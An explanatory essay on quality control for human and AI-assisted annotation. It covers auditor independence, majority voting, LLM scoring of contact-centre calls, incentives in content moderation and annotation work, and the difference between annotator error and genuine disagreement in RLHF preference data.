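|---|---|---|---|
| Each auditor independently catches 60% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Half of the errors are easy (90% caught) and half are hard (30% caught) | 40% | 25% | 17% |
| All auditors are blind to the same 30% of errors and catch 86% of the rest | 40% | 31% | 30% |
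| Later auditors see the earlier verdict and catch only 30% | 40% | 28% | 20% |

In the first three rows, each auditor working alone would catch 60% of the errors, so a firm could not tell which row applies by testing auditors one at a time. It would have to give several of them the same items and see whether they miss the same errors. Vague instructions would likely lead to the third row, since auditors who have all read the same sentence about grass will probably all overlook the gravel.

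Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check a drug before a patient gets it, which is the situation in the last row. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, observers found that nurses did more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most cases the first nurse had influenced the second, and those checks did not significantly reduce errors.

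*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observation and interview study in children's wards, gives some reasons. The wards were short of people and time, and the nurses knew the drugs and patients well. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. An auditor who looks at other people's outlines 250 times a day is in a similar position.

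The review recommends that the second nurse work from the original prescription and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards. Similarly, an auditor of preference labels would choose between the two responses before seeing the annotator's choice. But that takes about as long as labelling the pair, so the developer is paying for a second label.

### Correcting one label or collecting several

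If an independent check costs as much as a label, the developer could simply collect several labels for each pair and take the majority. Suppose each annotator is right with probability $q$, and they make mistakes independently. The chance that at least two out of three are right is

$$q^3+3q^2(1-q)$$

With $q$ at 75%, the majority is right 84% of the time. With five annotators it is right 90% of the time.

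Developers can get the same result with an average of 2.4 labels per pair if they collect two and ask for a third only when the first two disagree. A label is right 90% of the time when the first two annotators agree, but only 75% of the time when a third vote is needed, which is no better than a single annotator's label. Expert review is therefore most useful for the pairs where the first two annotators disagree.

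Correction can still be better if the auditor is good. Suppose an auditor checks every label from a 75% accurate annotator and wrongly changes 3% of the correct ones. To match the 84% accuracy of the three-person majority, the auditor has to catch about 47% of the errors. Going by the targets of 65 and 250 images, a check takes about a quarter as long as a label, so correction would take roughly half as much work as the majority vote.

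Auditors who see the first answer may not reach 47%. In the experiment by Rädsch and colleagues, the best result was a reduction of about a third in severe errors, and two of the companies achieved almost no reduction. Outlining instruments differs from choosing between responses, so this is only a rough guide, but it favours independent labels.

Majority voting has the same weakness as layered checking, because annotators can share mistakes. Suppose 20% of pairs contain a fluent wrong answer that fools everyone, and annotators are right about 94% of the time on the rest. Each annotator is still 75% accurate overall, but the majority of three is right only 79% of the time, and adding more votes can't raise that above 80%. Where annotators differ in taste, voting also discards the minority's preference.

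### Software that scores everything

Most contact centres and many annotation projects couldn't afford several human labels for every item. Software can score every item, and vendors have promoted it heavily in 2025 and 2026. In destinationCRM's *Should Machines Be Quality Scoring Machines*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester attributes the renewed interest partly to general excitement about generative AI.

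The vendors make large claims. Tyagi, in *The Quality Intelligence Revolution*, promotes a product from his employer, Cisco, that scores every interaction. In a leaflet for the same product, Webex (2026), Cisco's contact-centre brand, promises "consistent and unbiased results". McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* estimates, from the firm's own early work with clients, that a largely automated process could be more than 90% accurate, compared with 70 to 80% for manual scoring, and cut costs by more than half. These accuracy figures also depend on who supplied the reference scores, which matters a great deal if human scorers are wrong about a quarter of the time.

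Measured results are more mixed. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 language models on 3,000 transcripts of real calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker had acknowledged the customer's concern. Their accuracy ranged from 66% to 94% and averaged 82%. The best models reach McKinsey's figure, but the average accuracy is only slightly above McKinsey's range for people.

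Mayilvaghanan and colleagues then changed details that should not matter, such as the worker's name or how often the worker said "please". Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Some flips may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently twice. More accurate models weren't necessarily fairer, and telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which sells software of this kind, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

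Information about the worker's past had the largest effects, flipping up to 16.4% of verdicts. A nurse who has seen a colleague's check has much the same problem. An operator can easily leave earlier scores and coaching notes out of the model's input, but it is harder to withhold this history from a team leader who has known the worker for years.

A model's performance also depends on what it has to score. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared human scores with those of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on 242 conversations between AI voice agents and customers. People took roughly 24 to 36 minutes to score each conversation, so automatic scoring is attractive.

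The average human scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns were between 76% and 97% of the models' averages. On two safety measures, the human averages were three to six times the models' for telephone-service conversations, but the gap was much smaller for retail. All three people who scored the conversations gave high safety scores in telephone service, so one unusual scorer can't explain the gap.

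These comparisons are between averages, and similar averages can hide a lot of disagreement about individual conversations. But a large gap is a problem. The two models had similar scores on most measures, so an operator who used the second to check the first would have had little warning about safety.

Larger comparisons exist for simpler tasks. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) compares an automatic evaluator with human labels on 12,980 records, chosen at random within groups. The evaluator scored 0.93 out of 1 for sorting conversations by topic and similar categories, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Only one person labelled each record. If two people would have disagreed on several per cent of the records, some of the evaluator's apparent errors are probably the annotators'. The paper recommends that several people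 label some of the same records in future rounds.

### Correcting a model with a human sample

A model that scores everything makes mistakes, and a small human sample is accurate but imprecise. An operator can combine the two. The model scores all $N$ items, people score a random sample of $n$ of them without seeing the model's verdicts, and the average difference in the sample corrects the average of the whole:

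$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in \text{sample}}(h_j-m_j)$$

Here $m$ is the model's score for an item and $h$ is the human score, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, this one doesn't require separate estimates of how often the model catches errors and how often it fails good work.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on long data-analysis tasks. A model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, and three people rechecked 450 of the answers between them without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 93.1%, with a kappa of 0.86. The model passed 22 answers that the people failed and failed 9 that they passed, so its pass rate on these answers was 2.9 percentage points too high (13 in 450).

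Suppose the 450 answers were a random sample from a very large set, and the model passed 50% of that set. The corrected pass rate is 47.1%, with a margin of error of 2.4 points at 95% confidence. The 450 human verdicts alone would give a margin of about 4.6 points, and it would take around 1,650 of them to match the combined estimate. The combined estimate is more precise because the people and the model usually agree, so the difference between their verdicts varies much less than the verdicts themselves. If the model guessed at random, the correction would add noise, and the human verdicts alone would give a better estimate.

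The correction applies to the average and may be badly wrong for a particular group. Camuffo and colleagues point out that even a model with 95% accuracy can seriously distort results if its errors are related to what the user is studying. Suppose a model wrongly fails 5% of a company's calls, and all of those calls come from one site that handles a fifth of the total. It then wrongly fails a quarter of that site's calls. Adding 5 points to every site's score would leave this site 20 points too low and make the others 5 points too high. To compare sites, an operator therefore needs a large enough sample of calls checked by people from each one. Doing the same for individual workers is rarely affordable.

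Many products instead collect human corrections as overrides. In the system Tyagi describes, supervisors can see the model's score and written reasons, and override the score if they disagree. Once enough overrides accumulate, the model is retrained on them. This may well improve the model, but overrides are a poor substitute for a random sample. Like the second nurse, the supervisor has already seen the answer being checked, and workers are much more likely to complain about a score that is too low than one that is too high.

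Suppose a model wrongly fails 40 calls in a month and wrongly passes another 40, so its overall pass rate is correct. Supervisors overturn 30 of the wrong fails, because workers complained, and only two of the wrong passes. These overrides make the model look far too strict. Retraining it on them without adjustment may make it too lenient, and overrides would then decrease because fewer workers had reason to complain. Scoring a few hundred randomly chosen calls blind each month would reveal the shift.

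### Mistakes that people and models share

A sample scored by people can correct a model's scores only where the people are right. With the refused refunds, for example, the auditor and the model may make the same mistake. If they do, the difference between their scores is zero and the formula makes no correction.

High agreement with people can therefore be misleading. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed 900 chatbot responses, with about five workers per response. OpenAI's model o3 agreed with the average human score better than individual workers agreed with the average of the others (0.58 against 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha). The model is therefore a better stand-in for this crowd than a single worker is, partly because one person's score is noisy. But the model would have scored just as well if it had shared the crowd's mistakes. When the researchers read some of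 the disagreements, they tended to side with the model.

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) tested this more directly. Five models and three people applied a set of 72 codes to messages from schoolteachers, and an expert compared their work without knowing who or what had produced it. The expert preferred the human coding 51.5% of the time and the model coding 48.5%, which was not a significant difference. On several codes, the people agreed with one another, but the expert preferred the model's interpretation. Using those people's labels to correct the model on those codes would probably make the results worse.

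Still, an expert's preference doesn't prove who was right, and the overall tie hides large differences between codes. The study concluded that models were better for twelve codes and people for fifteen. For another sixteen, it recommended using the model and sending only low-confidence cases to people.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes, because the models may also make the same mistakes as one another. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of graduate students' essays, the models' scores agreed with one another much more than with the human assessors' scores. Three models that vote the same way may therefore provide little more evidence than one. An operator can check for this by counting how often the models are wrong on the same items in the sample that people checked.

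The best protection is evidence that neither the model nor the first human checker had. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes audits that gather such evidence for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. Every month, state auditors re-interview a random sample of households and collect new information about their circumstances. The official error rate comes from these reviews. Chohlas-Wood simulated adding an AI system that would read every case file before payment and flag possible errors for staff to check.

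In the simulation, using statistical risk scores alone to choose cases for checking cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags. That result depends mainly on the assumptions that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they check. The combined approach kept its advantage under a wide range of other assumptions. Even at the assumed rates, the system would miss income that a household never reported, because it would not appear in the file. The auditors have a chance of finding it because they go back and ask.

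## Pay, targets and disputes

A quality score works differently once somebody's pay or job depends on it. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes managers who used similar feedback both to coach workers and to evaluate their performance. Workers being coached could adopt the suggestions that made sense and ignore the rest, but in evaluations much of the context was lost and the results became somewhat arbitrary. When pay or jobs are at stake, workers, auditors and suppliers also have a reason to raise the score in the easiest way, which may not be to do better work.

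### Accuracy targets in content moderation

The closest precedent for annotation is outsourced content moderation, where workers decide which posts on a social network break its rules. The best public figures are seven or eight years old. In 2018, Vice reported that Facebook aimed for an error rate below 1% on more than 10 million posts a week. For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, which moderated posts for Facebook in Phoenix, Arizona. The site never met Facebook's accuracy target of 95% for long, and its accuracy was about 92% when Newton wrote. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that Cognizant's site in Tampa regularly missed a target of 98%.

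A moderator in Phoenix made about 1,500 decisions a week. A Cognizant auditor, who earned a dollar an hour more than the moderators, scored 50 or 60 of those decisions, chosen at random, and Facebook staff then checked some of the auditor's decisions. Removing a post for the wrong reason counted as an error even if the post should have been removed. Moderators who scored below the 95% target risked their jobs. But with so few audits, a moderator who was right exactly 95% of the time would have missed the target in about half of all weeks.

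Facebook told Newton that these accounts didn't reflect most contractors' everyday experience. Five workers he met on a site visit said they felt safe and supported, but their boss was sitting beside them.

In Phoenix, a moderator's decision counted as accurate if it agreed with Facebook's. One moderator had to leave up a post he found offensive, which called for autistic people to be sterilised. Facebook's policy did not protect autism in the way it protected race and gender, so removing the post would have counted as an error.

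Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, found that similar authority shapes annotation. They spent several weeks at two image-labeling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews. Clients turned their own needs into categories and instructions, managers passed these down, and people at the companies largely came to treat them as natural. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed biased labels to annotators' personal views. Miceli and colleagues recommend documenting the decisions behind the categories and instructions along with the data.

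A client has the right to decide what its product should do, but a supplier that wants to keep the contract has little reason to point out a bad category.

### How scores rise when the work doesn't improve

Paying per item rewards speed. Suppose an annotator earns $0.75 per comparison and needs three minutes to read both responses carefully, earning $15 an hour. Skimming takes one minute and earns $45 an hour. If skimming raises the error rate from 10% to 25% and the client audits 5% of labels, even perfect auditors will find only 0.75 errors per hour of skimming and 0.1 per hour of careful work. The client would have to deduct about $46 for each error found to remove the advantage of skimming. A careful annotator would then lose three hours' pay roughly every ten hours.

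Pricing is easier to change. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a flat rate with quality measures may encourage better work than payment per item. Greene rates firms that pay annotators a salary highest, and warns of a "race to the bottom" when clients choose suppliers on price alone. Hourly pay lets people work slowly, so vendors often set time limits, which can bring back the pressure to skim that comes with payment per item.

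Workers may also choose the answer that is least likely to get them into trouble. A policy manager in Phoenix told Newton that most posts there were benign. If 95% of the posts in a queue are harmless, a moderator who allows everything will be 95% accurate but catch no violations. If managers punish missed violations more than needless removals, moderators are safer removing anything doubtful. The remedy is to report the share of violations caught separately from the share of harmless posts removed, and to put enough known violations in the queue to measure the former.

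Bonuses for agreement encourage annotators to guess what their colleagues will choose. Suppose someone prefers the shorter of two responses but expects 70% of colleagues to prefer the longer one. If those colleagues label honestly, choosing the shorter response will match a random colleague's label 30% of the time, and choosing the longer one will match it 70% of the time. If everyone follows the expected majority, a real 70–30 split will look unanimous. Managers should therefore hide annotators' choices from one another and tie pay to accuracy only where the right answer is certain. Greene also recommends using statistical tests and records of IP addresses to detect annotators who secretly work together, and gives lower ratings to firms that automatically reject minority opinions.

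Auditors may score their coworkers leniently. Cognizant officially prohibited moderators from lobbying auditors, but two former auditors told Newton that it happened regularly. One said moderators had confronted and tried to intimidate him five or six times in a year, and he began bringing a gun to work. Friendship presumably also makes auditors more lenient. The auditors' employer benefits from lenient scores too if the client has set it a target.

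The Medicare help line avoided some of this by having a separate contractor evaluate calls. A client can also arrange blind re-scoring, in which someone outside the production line scores a random selection of audited items without seeing the worker's name or the first score. If the auditors found errors in 4% of the items and the second scorers find them in 9%, either the auditors are too lenient or the two groups understand the standard differently. The selection has to include items that passed the audit, because any errors that lenient auditors let through would be among them.

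Suppliers, too, can report what the client wants to see. Moderators told Newton that Cognizant's managers discouraged them from raising questions with Facebook, apparently because they feared annoying the client. When the official rules didn't cover images of choking, a team leader made up a rule. If auditors apply the same rule, their scores won't show that the official rules have a gap.

A supplier that faces a contract penalty might measure accuracy after correcting the errors, or leave out disputed items. Greene considers it unacceptable to report accuracy without explaining the calculation, or to discard flawed data instead of correcting it. Discarding flawed data can make the remaining data unrepresentative. The client can best protect itself by drawing its own random sample from the original labels. It should also exempt errors caused by unclear instructions from penalties, so that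 the supplier has no reason to hide them.

### What annotation workers report

Annotators have recently described similar pressures. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. Half of the respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat unclear, and another 36% said they were very unclear. Of the 69% who had to meet estimated task times, more than half said the times were often too short for accurate work. Thirty-one percent of respondents had been suspended, 88% of them without pay.

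The union and TechEquity found respondents through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers are probably overrepresented. The percentages are weak evidence about the whole industry, but the individual accounts show how a target can affect the labels. One worker had five minutes to check videos up to three hours long for rule violations, and said that any extra time was unpaid. Another said they were expected to reach 97% accuracy, based on documents that didn't cover many of the AI responses.

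The better-paid expert marketplaces have some of the same problems. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge, which 科技迷M (2026) published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. Nearly all said that as projects went on, the requirements grew while the time limits and pay shrank. Mercor removed people who couldn't keep up. One writer turned off the timer while he read instructions, and worked unpaid when he exceeded the limit. If many people do this, managers will think the tasks take less time than they do, and may shorten the limits again.

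Workers can also be removed without any obvious connection to the quality of their work. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, according to Longreads (2026). Mercor replied that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that some of Mercor's contractors call the pay excellent.

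Companies have reasons for the secrecy and monitoring. Confidentiality agreements protected Facebook's moderators from angry users and kept users' personal data from being disclosed. A worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the platform gives little explanation when it suspends workers, to avoid helping scammers. Data companies told Dzieza that they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about the monitoring of European workers on Scale AI's platform Outlier. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports Scale's reply that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

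Some secrecy is necessary, since known-answer items don't work if annotators can recognise them. But a firm can tell a worker which rule they broke without revealing how it found out, and it can show the evidence to an independent person who hears appeals.

### What disputes can measure

Workers often know when a score is wrong, so a dispute process can provide evidence about the auditors. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a non-expert had marked down their work. Managers often told workers that it was "a numbers game" and that they should raise their average by doing more good work, instead of dealing properly with appeals. That might restore the worker's average, but it wouldn't show whether the auditor had made a mistake.

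Suppose auditors check 1,000 decisions, of which 80 are wrong. They catch 56 of the errors, miss 24, and wrongly fail 28 good decisions. Workers then appeal, and a panel correctly overturns 24 of the 28 unfair fails. Appeals don't correct the 24 missed errors, and neither do supervisors' overrides of a model's scores. The reported error rate therefore drops from 8.4% to 6.0%, further from the true 8%. The operator should correct the workers' individual scores but estimate the overall error rate from a blind re-score.

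The overturned scores still show that at least 24 of the 84 fails, or 29%, were the auditors' mistakes. This is a minimum because some workers won't bother or dare to appeal. The share of appeals that succeed is a poorer guide to how often auditors are wrong, since workers mostly appeal when they expect to win.

Sorting the overturned scores by rule and by auditor also helps. If 15 of the 24 concern one rule and come from several auditors, the rule is probably unclear. If most come from one auditor, that person needs calibration. In Phoenix, six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction appeared at the top of their news feed. Many successful appeals about that instruction would have exposed the problem.

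The appeals in Phoenix were badly suited to such measurement. Moderators appealed to the auditors, so success depended partly on persuasion. Auditors checked about 55 of each moderator's decisions a week, so each overturned error raised the moderator's score by nearly two percentage points, which gave moderators a reason to appeal every time. Cognizant later required a more experienced worker to approve an appeal first. Some moderators who had missed too many points took their cases to Facebook, but Cognizant sometimes dismissed them before Facebook got to their cases.

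A better process would have a different auditor judge the item blind before any dismissal. Workers should also be paid for the time they spend on appeals, or those on piecework will tend to accept unfair scores.

### Labels chosen by chatbots

Workers under time pressure are also tempted to let a chatbot do the work. A retail expert told Dzieza that her time limit for each task had fallen from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Her job was to write requests that AI models would fail. She turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to write them, then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, to make it sound more human.

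Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of the three admitted to using it. Internal instructions described AI detectors as unreliable and forbade auditors to use them. Auditors were to judge the overall pattern instead, including signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. They were not to tell workers the reasons for their suspicion, because this would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said that it removes experts once it confirms they have used AI.

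Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often workers use AI to produce preference data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on one platform admitted using them for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed AI use. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that others may have missed it. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

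Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection of AI use is not yet feasible, even for written answers. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 mentioned an AI-like style and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. A preference label has no writing style to examine, and a worker who copies a chatbot's choice can avoid looking unusually fast by waiting before clicking.

Agreement checks may not catch annotators who copy a chatbot either. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between language models and human coders closely tracked agreement among the human coders. The 165 crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did. An annotator who copies a chatbot could therefore look more reliable than an honest colleague. Known-answer items with obvious answers would catch the contractor who told Cox that they sometimes chose responses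 at random or deliberately picked the worst one, but a chatbot would probably answer those items correctly.

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a more promising kind of test, which examines the information in the answers instead of their wording. A simple version would use pairs on which trusted annotators and popular chatbots usually disagree. If honest annotators agree with the chatbot on 30% of these pairs, someone who copies its answers on half of them will agree with it on 65%. A manager who questions everyone who agrees with it on at least 10 of 20 pairs will catch about 95% of such copiers, but will also question about 5% of honest annotators.

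Among 1,000 honest annotators, that would still mean about 50 false suspicions, and someone whose taste resembles the chatbot's could fail repeatedly. A failure should lead to a closer look before anyone loses their job. For example, a manager could ask the annotator to judge some new pairs during a video call and explain the choices.

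## Disagreement that is not error

The most serious objection to using outsourcing methods on preference data is that those that push annotators towards one answer can erase real differences between people. A bank that outsources its phone line can decide which answers about refunds are correct because it wrote the refund policy, but nobody has that authority over whether a short answer is nicer to read than a long one.

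Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two data sets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where everybody had at most a slight preference. The researchers read 50 disputed pairs from each data set and noted the likely causes, often several per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and an unclear request in 20% and 22%. Errors in a response were a cause in only 14% and 24%.

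The researchers inferred these causes from the pairs and did not ask the annotators. A careless click on the shorter of two responses looks the same as a preference for brevity. Without the same count for undisputed pairs, it is hard to know how much length contributed to the disagreement.

A survey by Zhang and colleagues on the Community Alignment team gives more direct evidence that tastes differ. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses to everyday prompts, and had selected most of the responses to express different values. A grieving user, for example, might get a spiritual reply or a secular one. People's choices varied widely within every country. The team also found that when a model generated four responses in the usual way, 60 to 80% of the sets lacked any response expressing one of the less common values. Annotators may therefore agree only because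 nobody offered them the response they would have preferred.

Developers still often remove disagreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes collecting up to five annotations per response, keeping the three that agreed most, and removing annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Together with other filtering, this excluded about half of all annotations. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that one true preference lies behind conflicting labels, even on controversial topics, and estimates each annotator's reliability on that basis. Suppose seven annotators always prefer brief answers and three always prefer thorough ones. A simple version of this method would rate the seven as reliable and the three as almost always wrong, even though none of the ten is mistaken about their own preference.

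### Right answers and stable tastes

The objection applies to only part of the work. Code passes its tests or fails them, a medicine has a correct dose, and anyone can check whether a response is in French. For such attributes, developers can use every quality-control method that contact centres use. A developer can also set its own policies, such as which requests a model should refuse, just as a contact centre's client can, and annotators can apply a policy they dislike.

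In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own views and the data set works like an opinion survey. They advise teams to choose one approach openly. A team that asks for personal opinions and then penalises the unusual ones follows neither approach properly.

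Tastes have no right answer, but they should at least be stable, and repeating comparisons can test whether they are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If they had fixed preferences on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, their preferences were fixed on only 36% of pairs.

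The sample is tiny, and counting a switch to "about the same" as a change makes people look less stable. But these people were judging answers to their own questions, so they should have been unusually good judges. When two annotators disagree, we can't assume they have different tastes, since annotators often disagree with themselves.

### Four kinds of answer

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether a label records a preference at all before deciding how to combine labels. Survey researchers have worried about this since at least 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. The paper distinguishes four kinds of answer.

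| Kind of answer | What the annotator does | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers only because the task requires it | Different answers to the same item at different times | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | The answer changes with the wording | Ask the question better |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the item or the task | Illogical answers on clear cases | Fix the task or screen annotators |
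| Genuine preference | Expresses a real taste or value | The answer survives repetition and rewording | Train on it, and allow for differences between people |

One proposal is to test an annotator's consistency in four ways: repeating an item, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and comparing answers to related items. Answers that change with the order suggest that the annotator is taking shortcuts. Incoherent answers to related items suggest that the annotator has no attitude on the matter, or one that is still unsettled.

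Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a data set in which people talked to chatbots and scored the responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where someone had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the user's message.

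The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and 4 as measurement artefacts. The remaining case was a genuine but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement. All 44 cases were inconsistent ones, so the result doesn't imply that 57% of all preference labels are non-attitudes.

The classification is also partly circular. The researchers assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. PRISM's participants often scored a response alongside those of other models, so they might reasonably have given the same greeting a lower score when it appeared beside a better one.

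A larger problem is that the paper's estimate of how common inconsistency is in PRISM includes pairs of different responses, which people ought to score differently. It counts 136 inconsistencies, about 20% of the similar pairs examined, but only 65 of them involved identical responses.

For the second test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which the same 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers considered three pairs of requests to mean the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings of such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the other 0. In another four pairs, one request was clearly worse than the other, and in 7.9% of cases people rated the milder one over 15 points higher.

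Inattention probably doesn't explain all of this, because PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks. But nobody rated the same wording twice, so some of the 16.7% may come from ratings that vary even when the wording stays the same. A single researcher also decided which requests were equivalent. On average, people rated one of the reactor requests 15 points higher than the other, so many of them may have seen a real difference between the two.

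*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, and that more educated people gave lower ones. It concludes that disagreement is more than noise, which seems right. But the raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, compared with 27.3% for the content of the requests. Much of the rest could be individual taste or noise, and one rating per person can't separate the two.

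### Removing inconsistent raters

If some answers are noise, one obvious remedy is removing the raters who produce the most. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms by splitting the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

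The paper also reports that filtering flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Its appendix lists 17 flips when panels of five came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Seventeen out of 150 is 11.3%, so the 18.6% appears to combine both sets of flips. Verdicts in PluriHarms are also unusually easy to flip, because its creators aimed for 64% of the requests to be near the middle of the harm scale. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many flips occur without selecting for consistency.

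The measure of inconsistency is a more serious problem. PluriHarms has no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm, and looked at how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

Each random set contains as many requests as the theme. A ratio near 0 means the person rates everything in the theme alike, and a ratio of 1 means the ratings vary as much as they do in a random set. But requests within a theme can range from mild to severe, so a careful rater should give them different scores.

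Suppose there are 20 requests, ten about self-harm and ten about various milder topics. A strict rater gives 100 to nine of the self-harm requests and three of the others, and 0 to the rest. A lenient rater gives 100 only to the three worst self-harm requests. Each rater has a fixed threshold and would give the same ratings again tomorrow. But the strict rater's ratio for self-harm is about 0.4, and the lenient rater's is about 1.7.

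So the measure can label people inconsistent because they are lenient. This may explain part of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) that Ghafouri and colleagues found between inconsistency and average harm rating. If so, a developer who removed the "inconsistent" half would remove a more lenient point of view. Demographic checks might not reveal this, because traits such as age, education and politics hardly predicted who was inconsistent.

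A shift in the average doesn't prove that removal causes bias, either. People who rate at random average about 50, so removing them from data on mostly harmful requests should raise the average. A developer needs repeated items to tell random ratings from real disagreement. If people who rate repeated items inconsistently also hold different views on the items they answer consistently, removing them will change whose opinions the data represents. The developer should then at least report the results with and without them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the trained model.

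### One word, two readings

Repeating items can't reveal that annotators interpret a question differently if each annotator is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each can give the same answer every time an item is repeated, even though at least one of them is judging something other than what the developer meant.

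Suppose half of a large team reads the word one way and half the other, and the team compares pairs in which one response is more informative and the other is warmer. The first half picks the informative response 90% of the time, and the second half picks it 10% of the time. An annotator who judges the same pairs twice will make the same choice on 82% of them, but two annotators chosen at random will agree on only 50%, as if they had tossed coins. A manager who looked only at agreement between annotators would think the whole team was guessing.

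Statisticians look for differences in interpretation by analyzing differential item functioning, which means finding items that two groups answer differently even though they answer comparable items alike. Interviewing some annotators about how they understood the instructions is simpler and may be enough. A longer definition of "helpful" may not solve the problem, because people will interpret it differently too.

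It is usually better to ask separately which response is more informative and which is more supportive. If both groups then give the same answers, they see the responses alike, and their earlier disagreement came either from misunderstanding the word or from weighing the two qualities differently, which is a genuine preference. Asking which quality matters more for this user would distinguish the two explanations.

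### Strong preferences and the withheld annotator

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested whether asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response helps identify reliable labels. They used HelpSteer3, a preference data set from Nvidia. For each pair of responses, they withheld one annotator's judgement and kept the case only if the remaining annotators all preferred the same response. They then checked whether the withheld annotator preferred it too.

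| Average strength of the others' preference (1 to 3) | Withheld judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
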